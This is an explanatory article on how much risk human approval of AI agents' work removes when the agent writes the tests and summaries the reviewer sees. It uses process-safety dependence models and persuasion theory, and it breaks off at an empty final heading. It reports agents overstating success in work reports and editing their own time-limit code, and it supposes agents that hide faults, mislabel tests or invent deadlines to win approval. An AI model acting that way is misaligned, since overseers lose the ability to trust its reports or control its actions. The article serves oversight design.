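# Human approval as a safety control when AI agents produce the evidence reviewed

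## What a human sign-off is and what it means to count it as a control

Human approval, or sign-off, is a person's decision to let a proposed action, plan, product or release go ahead. Organisations have long used it to keep mistakes out of bank transfers, prescriptions and software. They now also use it for AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. An agent often needs a person's approval before it deletes a file or changes a live program. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some high-risk systems.

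An agent that proposes a change usually also writes the explanation for it, and often runs the tests. Everything the human approver sees before deciding is the *reviewed evidence*. When the agent produced most of that evidence, the approval relies on the agent it is supposed to check, so it's not obvious how much risk the approval removes.

### A change to a payment system

Suppose a coding agent works on an online shop's payment system. Sometimes the bank takes too long to answer and the shop loses the sale, so the agent writes a fix that sends the charge again after ten seconds without an answer. It opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code that waits for a reviewer's acceptance. The request contains the code, a report of 42 passing tests, and a summary stating that the change recovers lost sales and is safe to release. An engineer must accept or refuse it. The code has a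 fault that charges the customer twice if the bank took the money but answered late.

People use the word "approval" for the engineer's decision here, and also for three others that differ from it quite a lot.

Earlier in the job, the agent may have asked to run a single command, such as one that reads the customer database. Its software then shows a *permission prompt*, a yes-or-no request to approve one action before it runs. The approver can see the whole action but little of its context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) covers cases where a step that looks fine alone completes something nobody would have allowed.

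The agent may also have proposed a plan before it wrote any code. A plan is easy to correct, but approving it doesn't bind the agent to it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what an agent does. In the paper's example, experiments run by The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, ran past a time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code that set the limit. Developers seem to forget this gap easily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites interviews from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions.

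The pull request is already complete when the engineer reviews it, so they can in principle inspect every line. Later, someone more senior approves the release to all customers or, at an AI company, accepts a written argument that a new system is safe enough to deploy. That person seldom reads code and instead reads other people's approvals, including the engineer's, so a weak check lower down can count twice, once on its own and again as support for the senior approval.

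### How far the agent shaped the evidence

The engineer's evidence also comes in grades.

| Reviewed evidence | In the payment case | What the agent decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw action | The changed lines of code | What to do, and how readable to make it |
| Agent-run tests | 42 passes | Which tests to write and run, under what conditions |
| Agent-selected records | Extracts from the log of failed payments | Which entries to show |
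| Agent-written summary | "Safe to release" | Every word |

This order is rough. A log extract that the engineer can reopen in full is better evidence than a test run against a simulated bank that the agent wrote. Seeing the raw action helps only if the reviewer understands its consequences. The double charge can be found in the code, but the reviewer has to consider what happens when the bank answers late.

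Most of the measurements concern the bottom row. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem, 69.3% of the claims the researchers could classify overstated success. One agent reported a repair that "ensures tables exist" in a database. The agent had made the edit, but the new routine discarded every instruction it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

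Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a far lower figure, with descriptions clearly at odds with the code in 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 1.7% is best read as a measure of crude mismatches. It comes from an automatic score that compares features such as the length of the description and the types of file it mentions. A description that claims a fix the code doesn't make would pass, and on a hand-checked sample the score missed nearly half of the misaligned requests.

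Reviewers accepted 28.3% of those mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. This is weaker evidence for human review than it seems, because 234 of the 406 mismatched requests came from one tool, GitHub Copilot, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of these. Many may have been unfinished drafts, since the paper advises reviewers to look for empty changes and placeholder text. Without Copilot, the paper's counts give an acceptance rate of about 83% for the other requests and about 62% for the mismatched ones, so reviewers still accepted most of the mismatched requests.

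The closest evidence on agent-selected records comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models sets of files to review, and one task was to decide whether to ship a payments service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent failed to open every file, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. An engineer who bases a decision on such a report sees real findings from the files the agent opened, but no indication that it left others unopened.

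### Honest error, careless reporting, deception

The payment summary wrongly describes the change as safe. The cause of the error matters because a check that works against one cause may do nothing against another.

The agent may have made an honest error by assuming that banks reject repeated charges and building that assumption into the simulated bank in its tests. All 42 tests pass, and they would pass again if an engineer reran them. The engineer could find the fault by reading the bank's documentation.

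Or it could be careless reporting, where the summary mentions a test for late answers that doesn't exist. Comparing the summary with the test log shows this in a minute.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect. The agent might find the double charge but leave it out because mentioning it would put the approval at risk. It might also name an unrelated test "late answers" so that the summary and the log agree. The engineer needs evidence that the agent can't affect, or a check that it couldn't prepare for. The agent may also manipulate the engineer directly, for instance by inventing an urgent deadline. This is *social engineering*, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into granting access or approval.

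The rates above don't separate carelessness from deception. Smyth and colleagues count a report as overclaiming when the agent's own transcript contradicts it, whatever the reason, so their 80.4% is not a rate of lying. Such counts mostly exclude honest errors like the payment one, because an agent can describe its work accurately and still be wrong about the bank.

### What it takes to count as a control

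A *safety control* is a measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm, and whose effect somebody can state and check. The *credit* for a control is the reduction in risk that a risk assessment attributes to it. The natural metric for a reviewer is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer stops. If agents submit 40 harmful payment changes in a year and the engineer refuses 30 of them, the catch rate is 75%. An engineer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, so the rate means little without a count of the good changes the engineer refused.

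Chemical plants have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out when an operator's response to an alarm can count as a layer of protection. The response must be independent of the other protections and capable of preventing the accident. The plant must have data, usually from drills, showing that its operators succeed in time, and it must audit all of these conditions. Analysts may assume a 0.1 probability of failure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, follows explicit criteria and instructions, doesn't depend on several people acting together, and gets feedback that the action worked.

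Code review would usually fail at least two of those tests. The engineer rarely has explicit criteria for refusing a payment change, and may not learn of a bad decision for months. The comparison with alarms is loose, but it probably makes code review look better than it is, because an alarm signals a problem while a pull request comes with an assurance that there is none.

The most important condition here is *independence*. A check is independent if it is no more likely to fail when the thing it checks has failed. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive won't accept a claim for credit if the operator relies on the sensor and alarm display of the control system they are supposed to back up. When that system fails, the operator's information may fail with it. Similarly, an engineer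 who judges the payment change by the agent's test report is relying on the agent whose work they are supposed to check.

Reviewers can fail to use even good evidence because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the engineer never checks for late answers because the test report flags nothing about them. In a commission error, the engineer wrongly follows the summary's recommendation to accept. Better summaries may not help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes an interface that tells the reviewer what an action's consequences would be, but warns that a confident, wrong statement could produce automation bias instead of countering it.

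*Rubber-stamping* means approving without an examination that could have changed the decision. A long queue can cause it even when the reviewer doesn't trust the machine. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every agent action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a workflow also encourages approval when approving takes one click but rejecting takes a written justification.

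### What else a sign-off does

The sign-off would still serve a purpose even if the engineer never caught a fault. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a regulator might want a person to play in an automated decision, and correcting errors is only one of them.

A sign-off confirms what the user wants. Whether the shop should resend charges depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, so no test can settle it. A sign-off also assigns responsibility, so the company knows whom to ask when customers complain. But the person who signs off may take the blame for a failure they had no means to prevent. Passi and Singh use the established term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position.

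Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) object in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry saying "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved, or under which policy. Hopkins gives an example of the resulting problem in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the court had received the uncorrected one.

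Finally, a sign-off gives someone the power to stop an action, provided the agent can't proceed without approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the agent's own process may hold the credential for merging code, in which case the change can go live while the engineer is still reading it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request for approval notification rather than control if the agent makes it only after doing something irreversible.

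These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't by themselves justify crediting the sign-off with preventing double charges. If responsibility makes the engineer read more carefully, that will show up in the catch rate.

### Three answers

One view is that human approval counts as a control. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because ChatGPT asks before it takes consequential actions (quoted in Passi and Singh). AWS's security blog lists required pull-request approval, alongside automated checks, as a treatment for the risk of uncontrolled changes reaching live systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a more qualified version: people can't approve every step of a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points chosen to match the risk and reversibility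 of the action.

Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93% of the time when it ran alone. With a human reviewer, 44% of the accusations were wrong, which is still terrible. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap between these rates doesn't reliably measure what the reviewers added.

Mitchell and colleagues think approval counts for little as companies now practise it, because users face so many prompts that they stop paying attention, and long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need to spot faults. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security makes a similar complaint about attention, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the human overseer and have developers design for that person's needs. They hold that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that human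 "can independently see into the loop".

The remaining answer is that approval counts only if the approver has evidence that the agent did not produce, and somebody has measured how often the approver catches problems. Process-safety engineers already demand something close to this of plant operators. Lecture slides from UT Austin support the first condition, stating that "the agent's own report is not evidence". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues for the second, asking evaluators to test detection and the quality of intervention instead of noting that an approval button exists.

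Hopkins comes closest to holding both. He wants proof that reviewers catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions, and he describes a court case in which lawyers exposed a false AI-generated transcript by obtaining an independent one and finding 39 discrepancies. He also points out that if a tool saves ten minutes of drafting but an experienced colleague then spends fifteen minutes checking, the work has only shifted to the colleague.

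## How to calculate the risk a sign-off removes

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 payment changes in a year, and 40 of them would do harm. Call the harmful share *p*, here 0.04, and the engineer's catch rate *c*. A change does damage only if it is harmful and the engineer misses it, so the share of proposals that go live and do harm is p(1 − c). Without a reviewer that share would be p. The sign-off therefore divides the risk by

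p / [p(1 − c)] = 1/(1 − c)

The catch rate of 75% from the earlier example divides the risk by 4.

| Catch rate | Harmful changes released, of 40 | Risk divided by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 36 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 100 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 stops 16 more harmful changes a year, but the factor only rises from 1.1 to 2. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 stops fewer than four more, and the factor rises tenfold. If each failure costs the shop a refund, the number of changes stopped is what matters. If a single failure would be a disaster, the factor matters more, because it measures how much longer the shop can expect to go before one happens. But a large factor depends on a handful of misses, which are hard to count.

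Nobody knows the harmful share p, but it cancels out as long as adding a reviewer doesn't change it. If the shop lets the agent work on riskier code because somebody signs off, and p doubles to 0.08, an engineer with a catch rate of 0.5 releases 40 harmful changes a year, as many as the shop released on the old work without review.

The formula also treats all harms as equal. Suppose 39 of the 40 harmful changes would cost $100 each and the last would cost $1 million. An engineer who catches only the $100 changes has a catch rate of 97.5% and cuts the number of harmful changes by a factor of 40, but the expected loss falls by less than half a percent. For a risk assessment, c has to be the share of the *harm* that the reviewer stops.

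Agents can resubmit a refused change within a minute. If the fault is still there and the engineer judges each version independently, the engineer has to catch it every time, so the effective catch rate over k attempts is c^k. With c = 0.9 and three attempts, that rate is 0.73, and the risk reduction factor drops from 10 to 3.7. This estimate is pessimistic because an engineer who found the fault once will probably look for it again, but it is less pessimistic for teams that send resubmitted changes to whoever is free.

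### Why two 90% checks may not make 99%

Few companies rely on a single check. Say the tests miss 10% of harmful changes and the engineer also misses 10%. It's tempting to multiply these and get 1%, a factor of 100. The correct rule is

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(engineer misses, given that the tests missed)

Multiplying the tests' chance of missing a fault by the engineer's gives the chance that both miss it only if the two are independent, meaning the engineer is equally likely to miss a fault whether or not the tests missed it. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error, gives the same rule for nuclear plants.

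An engineer's catch rate can greatly overstate the risk their sign-off removes. Suppose tests flag 90 of 100 harmful changes. The engineer reads the failed tests and refuses all 90, then accepts the other ten, which passed every test. The engineer's catch rate is correctly measured at 90%. But if a failed test blocks a release anyway, the tests alone would have stopped the same 90 changes. The two checks together reduce the number of harmful changes released by a factor of 10, and the engineer contributes none of that reduction.

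Agent-written evidence makes this bad case more likely. In the payment example, one mistaken belief about the bank produced the fault, the passing tests and the summary. The agent might have included a warning if it had been unsure about the bank, but it was confidently wrong, so its report is reassuring about the thing that makes the change harmful.

Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several protections that look separate. The 1980 draft of an NRC handbook on human error, by Swain and Guttmann, gives an example. A technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three setpoints, the values at which a plant's instruments trigger a response. If the technician got each one wrong independently with probability 0.01, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But a mistake in the set-up, which also has probability 0.01, can make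 all three wrong. Swain and Guttmann judge that the technician would accept the first odd reading, become suspicious at the second 90% of the time, and otherwise accept the third as well. The probability that all three are wrong is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, a thousand times the figure for independent errors.

The agent's 42 tests all use the same simulated bank, just as the three calibrations all use the same set-up. But the engineer is worse off than the technician, because the test report contains no odd reading.

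Even a few shared failures make it much more likely that both protections fail together. In the beta-factor model, a standard way to treat common-cause failures in hardware, a fraction β of each protection's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If each protection fails with probability m, both fail with a probability of about βm + [(1 − β)m]². For m = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.00108, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 given by multiplying the two probabilities.

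Swain and Guttmann also describe a tax-preparation firm that relies on a customer's record of expenses. If the record is wrong but believable, the firm can do its arithmetic perfectly and still miss the error, as it would miss "any deliberate fabrication", because it has no other source. People who check their own tax returns catch more slips if they change the method, for example by adding a column upwards instead of downwards, although a badly written 3 may look like an 8 in both directions.

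An engineer who reruns the agent's 42 tests repeats the same check and can miss the same errors. New tests written against the agent's simulated bank check the work differently, but they inherit any errors in the simulation.

### What chemical plants require before giving credit

The process industries routinely use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) to decide how much risk reduction to credit to a safeguard. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the method became popular after a 2001 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety. For each pair of cause and consequence, analysts estimate how often the cause occurs and multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed. If a controller fails once in ten years, the operator's response to the alarm fails one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, they expect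 the accident about once in 10,000 years.

That multiplication needs independence, so a safeguard must pass some tests before its number enters the calculation. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* lists four characteristics of a valid layer:

- **Specific.** The safeguard addresses this particular accident. A general instruction to review the code isn't specific to double charges. An instruction to work out what happens when the bank answers late would be.
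- **Independent.** It doesn't rely on the thing whose failure starts the accident, or share parts with another layer that already has credit.
- **Dependable.** It works as often as the analysis assumes.
- **Auditable.** Somebody can inspect it and test it. A log of approvals shows that the engineer clicked, but an auditor would also want to know what happened when somebody planted a fault.

The independence test can exclude even equipment that is regularly inspected. In a worked case from Bridges and colleagues, an operator at a plant that draws liquid from storage spheres must switch to another sphere before the current one runs low. The plant has a level gauge with a low-level alarm, and it inspects both every year as regulations require. The analysts give them no credit, because the operator uses that gauge to decide when to switch, which makes it "part of the cause". They do consider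 crediting a separate level transmitter with its own alarm, which leaves the operator more than an hour to act. They also recommend describing the operator's response in a troubleshooting guide.

The operator and the action are the same in both cases, and only the source of the reading differs. The agent's test report is like the original gauge, because the agent relied on those tests to decide the change was ready. The bank's documentation, or a test account the bank runs, would be closer to the separate transmitter.

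### What an operator's response is worth

The usual failure probability for an alarm with an operator's response is 0.1, as in the strict conditions from Bridges and colleagues described earlier. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives the same number, provided the alarm shares no hardware, such as transmitters or network links, with the cause of the accident. In the formula, this is a catch rate of 0.9 and a factor of 10.

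Plants can't easily claim that an alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of 10. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts alarms that reduce risk by up to that much in a low-integrity class. Anything above 10 counts as a safety instrumented system and has to meet the engineering standard for those systems. The guidance deliberately leaves open what reliability to assign to the operator.

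HSE's definition of such an alarm function covers the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. The same decomposition is useful for a sign-off. To stop a harmful change, the evidence must reveal the fault, the engineer must notice it, and the refusal must actually block the release. So

c = P(evidence reveals the fault) × P(engineer notices, given that) × P(refusal holds, given both)

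Suppose the evidence shows 60% of the harmful faults, the engineer notices 90% of those, and 98% of refusals hold. The catch rate is then 0.53, so the sign-off reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.1. A perfect engineer whose refusals always held would raise that factor only to 2.5, because the evidence would still not show 40% of the faults.

Chambers says a layer of protection is not independent if its operator has other demands on their time or acts through equipment that belongs to another layer. Both problems also apply to code review. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, observes that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm sounds, and an engineer with six pull requests waiting is in the same position. The second problem would arise if the engineer could only block a release through a deployment tool that the agent controls.

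Industry practice varies a lot. Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical write in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* that many analyses credit operators with reducing risk, and that teams often struggle to tell whether the credit is right. Some companies give no credit for a human layer, partly because a site's human error rate is hard to measure, according to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*.

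### Putting a number on dependence

LOPA mostly treats independence as a yes-or-no question, while Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) allows for degrees of independence. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories.

THERP starts with the probability N that a person fails at a task when nothing else influences them. If the preceding task has failed, the probability rises according to one of five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the handbook's equations, which appear below with N = 0.01. For the payment system, assume that all 40 harmful changes have passed the agent's tests, so the preceding check has failed. Assume also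 that the engineer is very good and would miss one fault in a hundred without the agent's influence.

| Dependence | Probability of a miss | With N = 0.01 | Risk divided by | Harmful changes released, of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 17 | 2.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 2.0 | 20.2 |
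| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

So a low level of dependence already costs the engineer most of the credit.

Yang and Park point out that the five equations can be written as one. The probability of a miss is a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that in a share a of cases the earlier failure makes the later check fail too, and in the rest the check works as if it stood alone. The probability of a miss can therefore never fall below a, however good the reviewer is, and the factor can never exceed 1/a, which is 20 for low dependence, 7 for moderate and 2 for high.

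At high dependence, an engineer who would miss one fault in four when working independently has a 0.625 probability of missing this one. For an engineer who would miss only one in a hundred, the probability is still 0.505. The shop would therefore reduce this probability far more by changing what its engineers see than by hiring better engineers.

The hard part is choosing the level of dependence. In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close in time and place, when they serve the same function, and when the people doing them have similar training and status. They also advise taking the higher level if in doubt. They call zero dependence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work, and they think complete dependence is unlikely there too.

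Bell and Swain (1983), in a companion procedure for the NRC, work through a case that resembles code review. During a leak of reactor coolant, one control-room operator works the panels while another is on the telephone, directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant. Bell and Swain expect the operator on the telephone to mostly trust the one at the panels, so they assign high dependence and judge that he will catch about half of the other's errors.

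High dependence seems fair for an engineer who reads the code with the agent's summary in mind and has other work to do. An engineer who reads only the summary and the test report is completely dependent for the double charge, since neither contains information about the real bank. Reading the bank's documentation before the summary might reduce dependence to low. These are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably move each by a level.

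Extra signatures reduce risk less than people expect. Under SPAR-H, analysts should assume at least moderate dependence for the second person who checks an action and at least high dependence for the third. The NRC's guidance limits this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for instance because they trust each other and fill in no form. A manager who approves a release because two engineers already have isn't standing over anyone's shoulder, but the reason for the rule seems to apply.

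Multiplying the miss rates of several sign-offs soon gives implausibly low estimates. Three independent checks that each miss 1% of faults would together miss one in a million. The SPAR-H guidance notes that this is about the probability that a man in his forties dies of a heart attack in any given hour, so an analyst working at that level has to count heart attacks as a possible cause of failure.

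### Do numbers from control rooms apply to code review?

These figures all come from plant operators and hardware, so they may not apply to engineers reviewing an AI agent's work. Operators respond to a known alarm with a practised action, whereas an engineer reviewing code may not know what kind of fault to look for. A stuck level gauge only gives a false reading, but an agent can also write a explanation of why its faulty evidence is correct.

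The THERP fractions are weakly supported even for nuclear plants. Yang and Park write that the fractions had no documented technical basis and that analysts have still used them unchanged for more than four decades. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann call the values interim and say they chose them to give believable answers. They had tried placing the levels at even quarters of the scale but dropped the idea because it put low dependence too far from independence.

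Yang and Park estimated dependence for eight pairs of actions by student operators on a reactor simulator. The estimates range from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. I wouldn't read much into that, because each pair had only 12 to 16 runs, including at least one in which both actions failed, and a single joint failure in so few runs produces a large estimate. The same student also performed both actions in each pair, one after the other, so the estimates are weak evidence about one person checking another.

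The SPAR-H guidance offers a subtler objection. It treats dependence as the rule among small steps, such as turning switches, but as the exception between whole events, where analysts should have to justify it. An engineer's review is a separate job, done by someone else and perhaps hours later, so on this view analysts should initially assume it is independent.

But under the guidance, dependence overturns that presumption when one mistaken picture of the situation carries over from one event to the next. The guidance lists misleading feedback as one cause, and quotes the reliability analyst Spurgin, who considers actions strongly connected when they rest on the same set of plant indications. An engineer who works from the agent's report is using the agent's indications, so the payment case involves dependence even under this more sceptical approach. According to the guidance, information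 from any source can break the dependence if it is enough to correct the mistaken picture.

These numbers don't carry over, so a code review shouldn't be credited with a tenfold risk reduction just because a chemical plant credits an alarm with one. The independence test still applies, because it follows from probability and holds for engineers and agents as much as for valves. Under the NRC's newer dependency guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, analysts also begin by checking whether two failures are independent or completely dependent. For cases in between, they work out how the earlier failure changes the conditions for the later action.

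Swain and Guttmann preferred data to their own formulas. They wrote that the best method is to count how often the second task fails when the first has failed. For a sign-off, this means counting how often engineers approve harmful changes that arrive with passing tests and a confident summary, as the agent would have presented them. A test using planted faults that the automated tests also catch would measure how engineers perform on a different and much easier task. Even a good measurement may go out of date if the agent starts choosing its evidence to win approval.

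The number of trials needed depends on how much risk reduction is claimed for the sign-off. If an engineer's true miss rate were 10%, they would catch 29 harmful changes in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight catches are reasonable support for claiming a factor of 10. Claiming a factor of 100 takes 299 straight catches. At 40 harmful changes a year, the shop could record 29 straight catches within a year, if it learned of every miss, but 299 would take about seven and a half years.

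## What can be learned from evidence supplied by an interested party

An interested party is someone who gains from a particular decision, such as a seller describing a product. An AI agent can behave like one even if it has no intentions. If developers reward an agent for work that people accept, it may learn to write reports that people accept. Economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from reports by interested parties, and auditors have rules for handling them.

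### The limit set by the report

Suppose the shop's agent now proposes 1,100 payment changes a year, 990 of them safe and 110 harmful, and the engineer decides on each one from the agent's report alone. If two changes come with identical reports, the engineer can treat them differently only by chance. So the engineer can tell safe changes from harmful ones only to the extent that their reports differ.

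Suppose the only thing in these reports related to safety is a warning, which appears on 30 of the harmful changes and 50 of the safe ones. An engineer who refuses those 80 catches 27% of the harmful changes. To catch more, the engineer has to refuse changes without evidence against them. Refusing half of the other 1,020 at random would stop about 40 more harmful changes and about 470 more safe ones. A committee of ten reading the same reports couldn't do any better.

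This is an example of the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory. The theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by their *mutual information*, which is zero when learning one leaves the other exactly as uncertain as before. If the decision depends on the truth only through the report, then

information the decision carries about the truth ≤ information the report carries about the truth

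Xie, in lecture notes for a Duke University course, gives the plain version: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

The inequality limits what a perfect reader could learn, so it isn't an argument against summaries. A real engineer with ten minutes may learn more from a good summary than from 3,000 lines of code. The inequality also stops applying in this form once the engineer has other information, such as a memory that this bank often answers late. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the matching result as "More data, more info", meaning that a second source can't reduce the information available. But it may add very little, for example when the engineer reruns the agent's own tests.

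### Persuading someone who reasons correctly

A reporter doesn't have to lie to win approvals that full information would have prevented. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an interested party can influence a decision-maker who understands exactly what the party is doing.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to decide correctly, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

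The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

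The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate overall. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about 70 defendants. With the investigation, she is also right about 70, because she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40.

Now put the agent in the prosecutor's place. The engineer knows that 90% of changes are safe but will approve only with at least 99% confidence, so without a report the engineer refuses everything. An agent that maximises approvals would label all 990 safe changes "safe", and then give some harmful ones the same label. If it does this for x harmful changes, the chance that a change labelled "safe" really is safe is

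990 / (990 + x)

An engineer may accept an agent's "safe" label only if at least 99% of the changes given that label are safe. If 990 of 1,100 changes are safe and 110 are harmful, the agent can label all the safe changes and 10 harmful ones "safe", because 990/1,000 = 0.99. The engineer then approves 1,000 of the 1,100 changes, or 90.9%, and 1% of those approved are unsafe. The agent has to label the other 100 harmful changes honestly, or the engineer would stop accepting its "safe" label.

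Measured as in the previous section, this sign-off catches 100 of 110 harmful changes and reduces the risk by a factor of 11. All of that protection comes from how much confidence the engineer demands.

| Confidence required | Changes approved, of 1,100 | Harmful changes approved | Risk divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,100 | 110 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,042 | 52 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 11 |
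| 99.9% | 991 | 1 | 111 |

The shop still gains nothing overall from these approvals. If 99% is the right threshold, one harmful change loses the shop as much as 99 safe ones earn it. The ten bad approvals therefore cancel the gains from the 990 good ones, and the shop would do as well by refusing every change.

The result is much worse if the engineer wrongly assumes the reports are candid. This engineer also requires 99% confidence, but believes the reports provide it. The agent can then label every change "safe", and the engineer approves all 1,100, including the 10% that are unsafe, for a catch rate of zero.

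Adding an outside test helps the trusting engineer most. Suppose a test catches 80% of harmful changes and never fails a safe one. The trusting engineer now releases 22 harmful changes instead of 110. The engineer who reasons correctly would release two instead of ten if the agent kept its old labels. But an agent that adapts to the test could label 50 harmful changes "safe". The test would catch 40, leaving ten among 1,000 approvals, the same 1% as before. To benefit, the engineer who reasons correctly has to demand more confidence or find a test that catches more than ten in eleven harmful changes.

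### What the persuasion result assumes

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reporter is committed to a reporting rule and that the other side knows the rule. Under this assumption, the agent can't relabel a change after finding out that it is harmful. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, as it does for American prosecutors holding evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling anyone. One version of an AI agent might come fairly close to meeting it. The shop can run that version thousands of times and measure how often it calls harmful changes safe, but the next version may follow a different rule.

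An agent with no such commitment would call every harmful change safe. An engineer who understood this would learn nothing from the label and refuse every change, so the agent would get fewer approvals than a committed one. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, outside some special cases, an interested party benefits from commitment exactly when its best reporting rule involves randomness, as it does in the investigation that incriminates three in seven innocent defendants.

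*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the intermediate case, where an official report follows a known rule but the interested party sometimes replaces it. In the payment case, suppose the agent can replace more than one report in eleven, whatever the change, and the engineer can't tell which reports were replaced. The agent would then label more than ten harmful changes "safe" through the replaced reports alone. An engineer who needs 99% confidence would have to refuse every change.

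Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the reporter a larger gain than commitment. The 90.9% is therefore the most any agent could achieve against an engineer who has no other evidence and reasons correctly. Reasoning correctly is a strong assumption, because the engineer must know both the share of harmful changes and the agent's reporting rule.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026) apply the same kind of model to a misaligned AI agent in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*. A person has to guess a string of yes-or-no facts, and the agent, which knows them all, wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. They prove that the agent's reports can raise the person's expected number of correct guesses by at most 50% over guessing from background knowledge alone. Such guessing already gets at least half the facts right on average, so even a perfectly honest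 agent could at most double the score.

If the facts are unrelated to each other, the result implies that the person, like the judge, gains nothing. If the facts are related, the person can gain something, and in one six-fact example does about 26% better. The model counts every wrong guess equally, so these figures don't apply to an engineer who fears a harmful approval far more than a wrong refusal.

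### When silence counts as bad news

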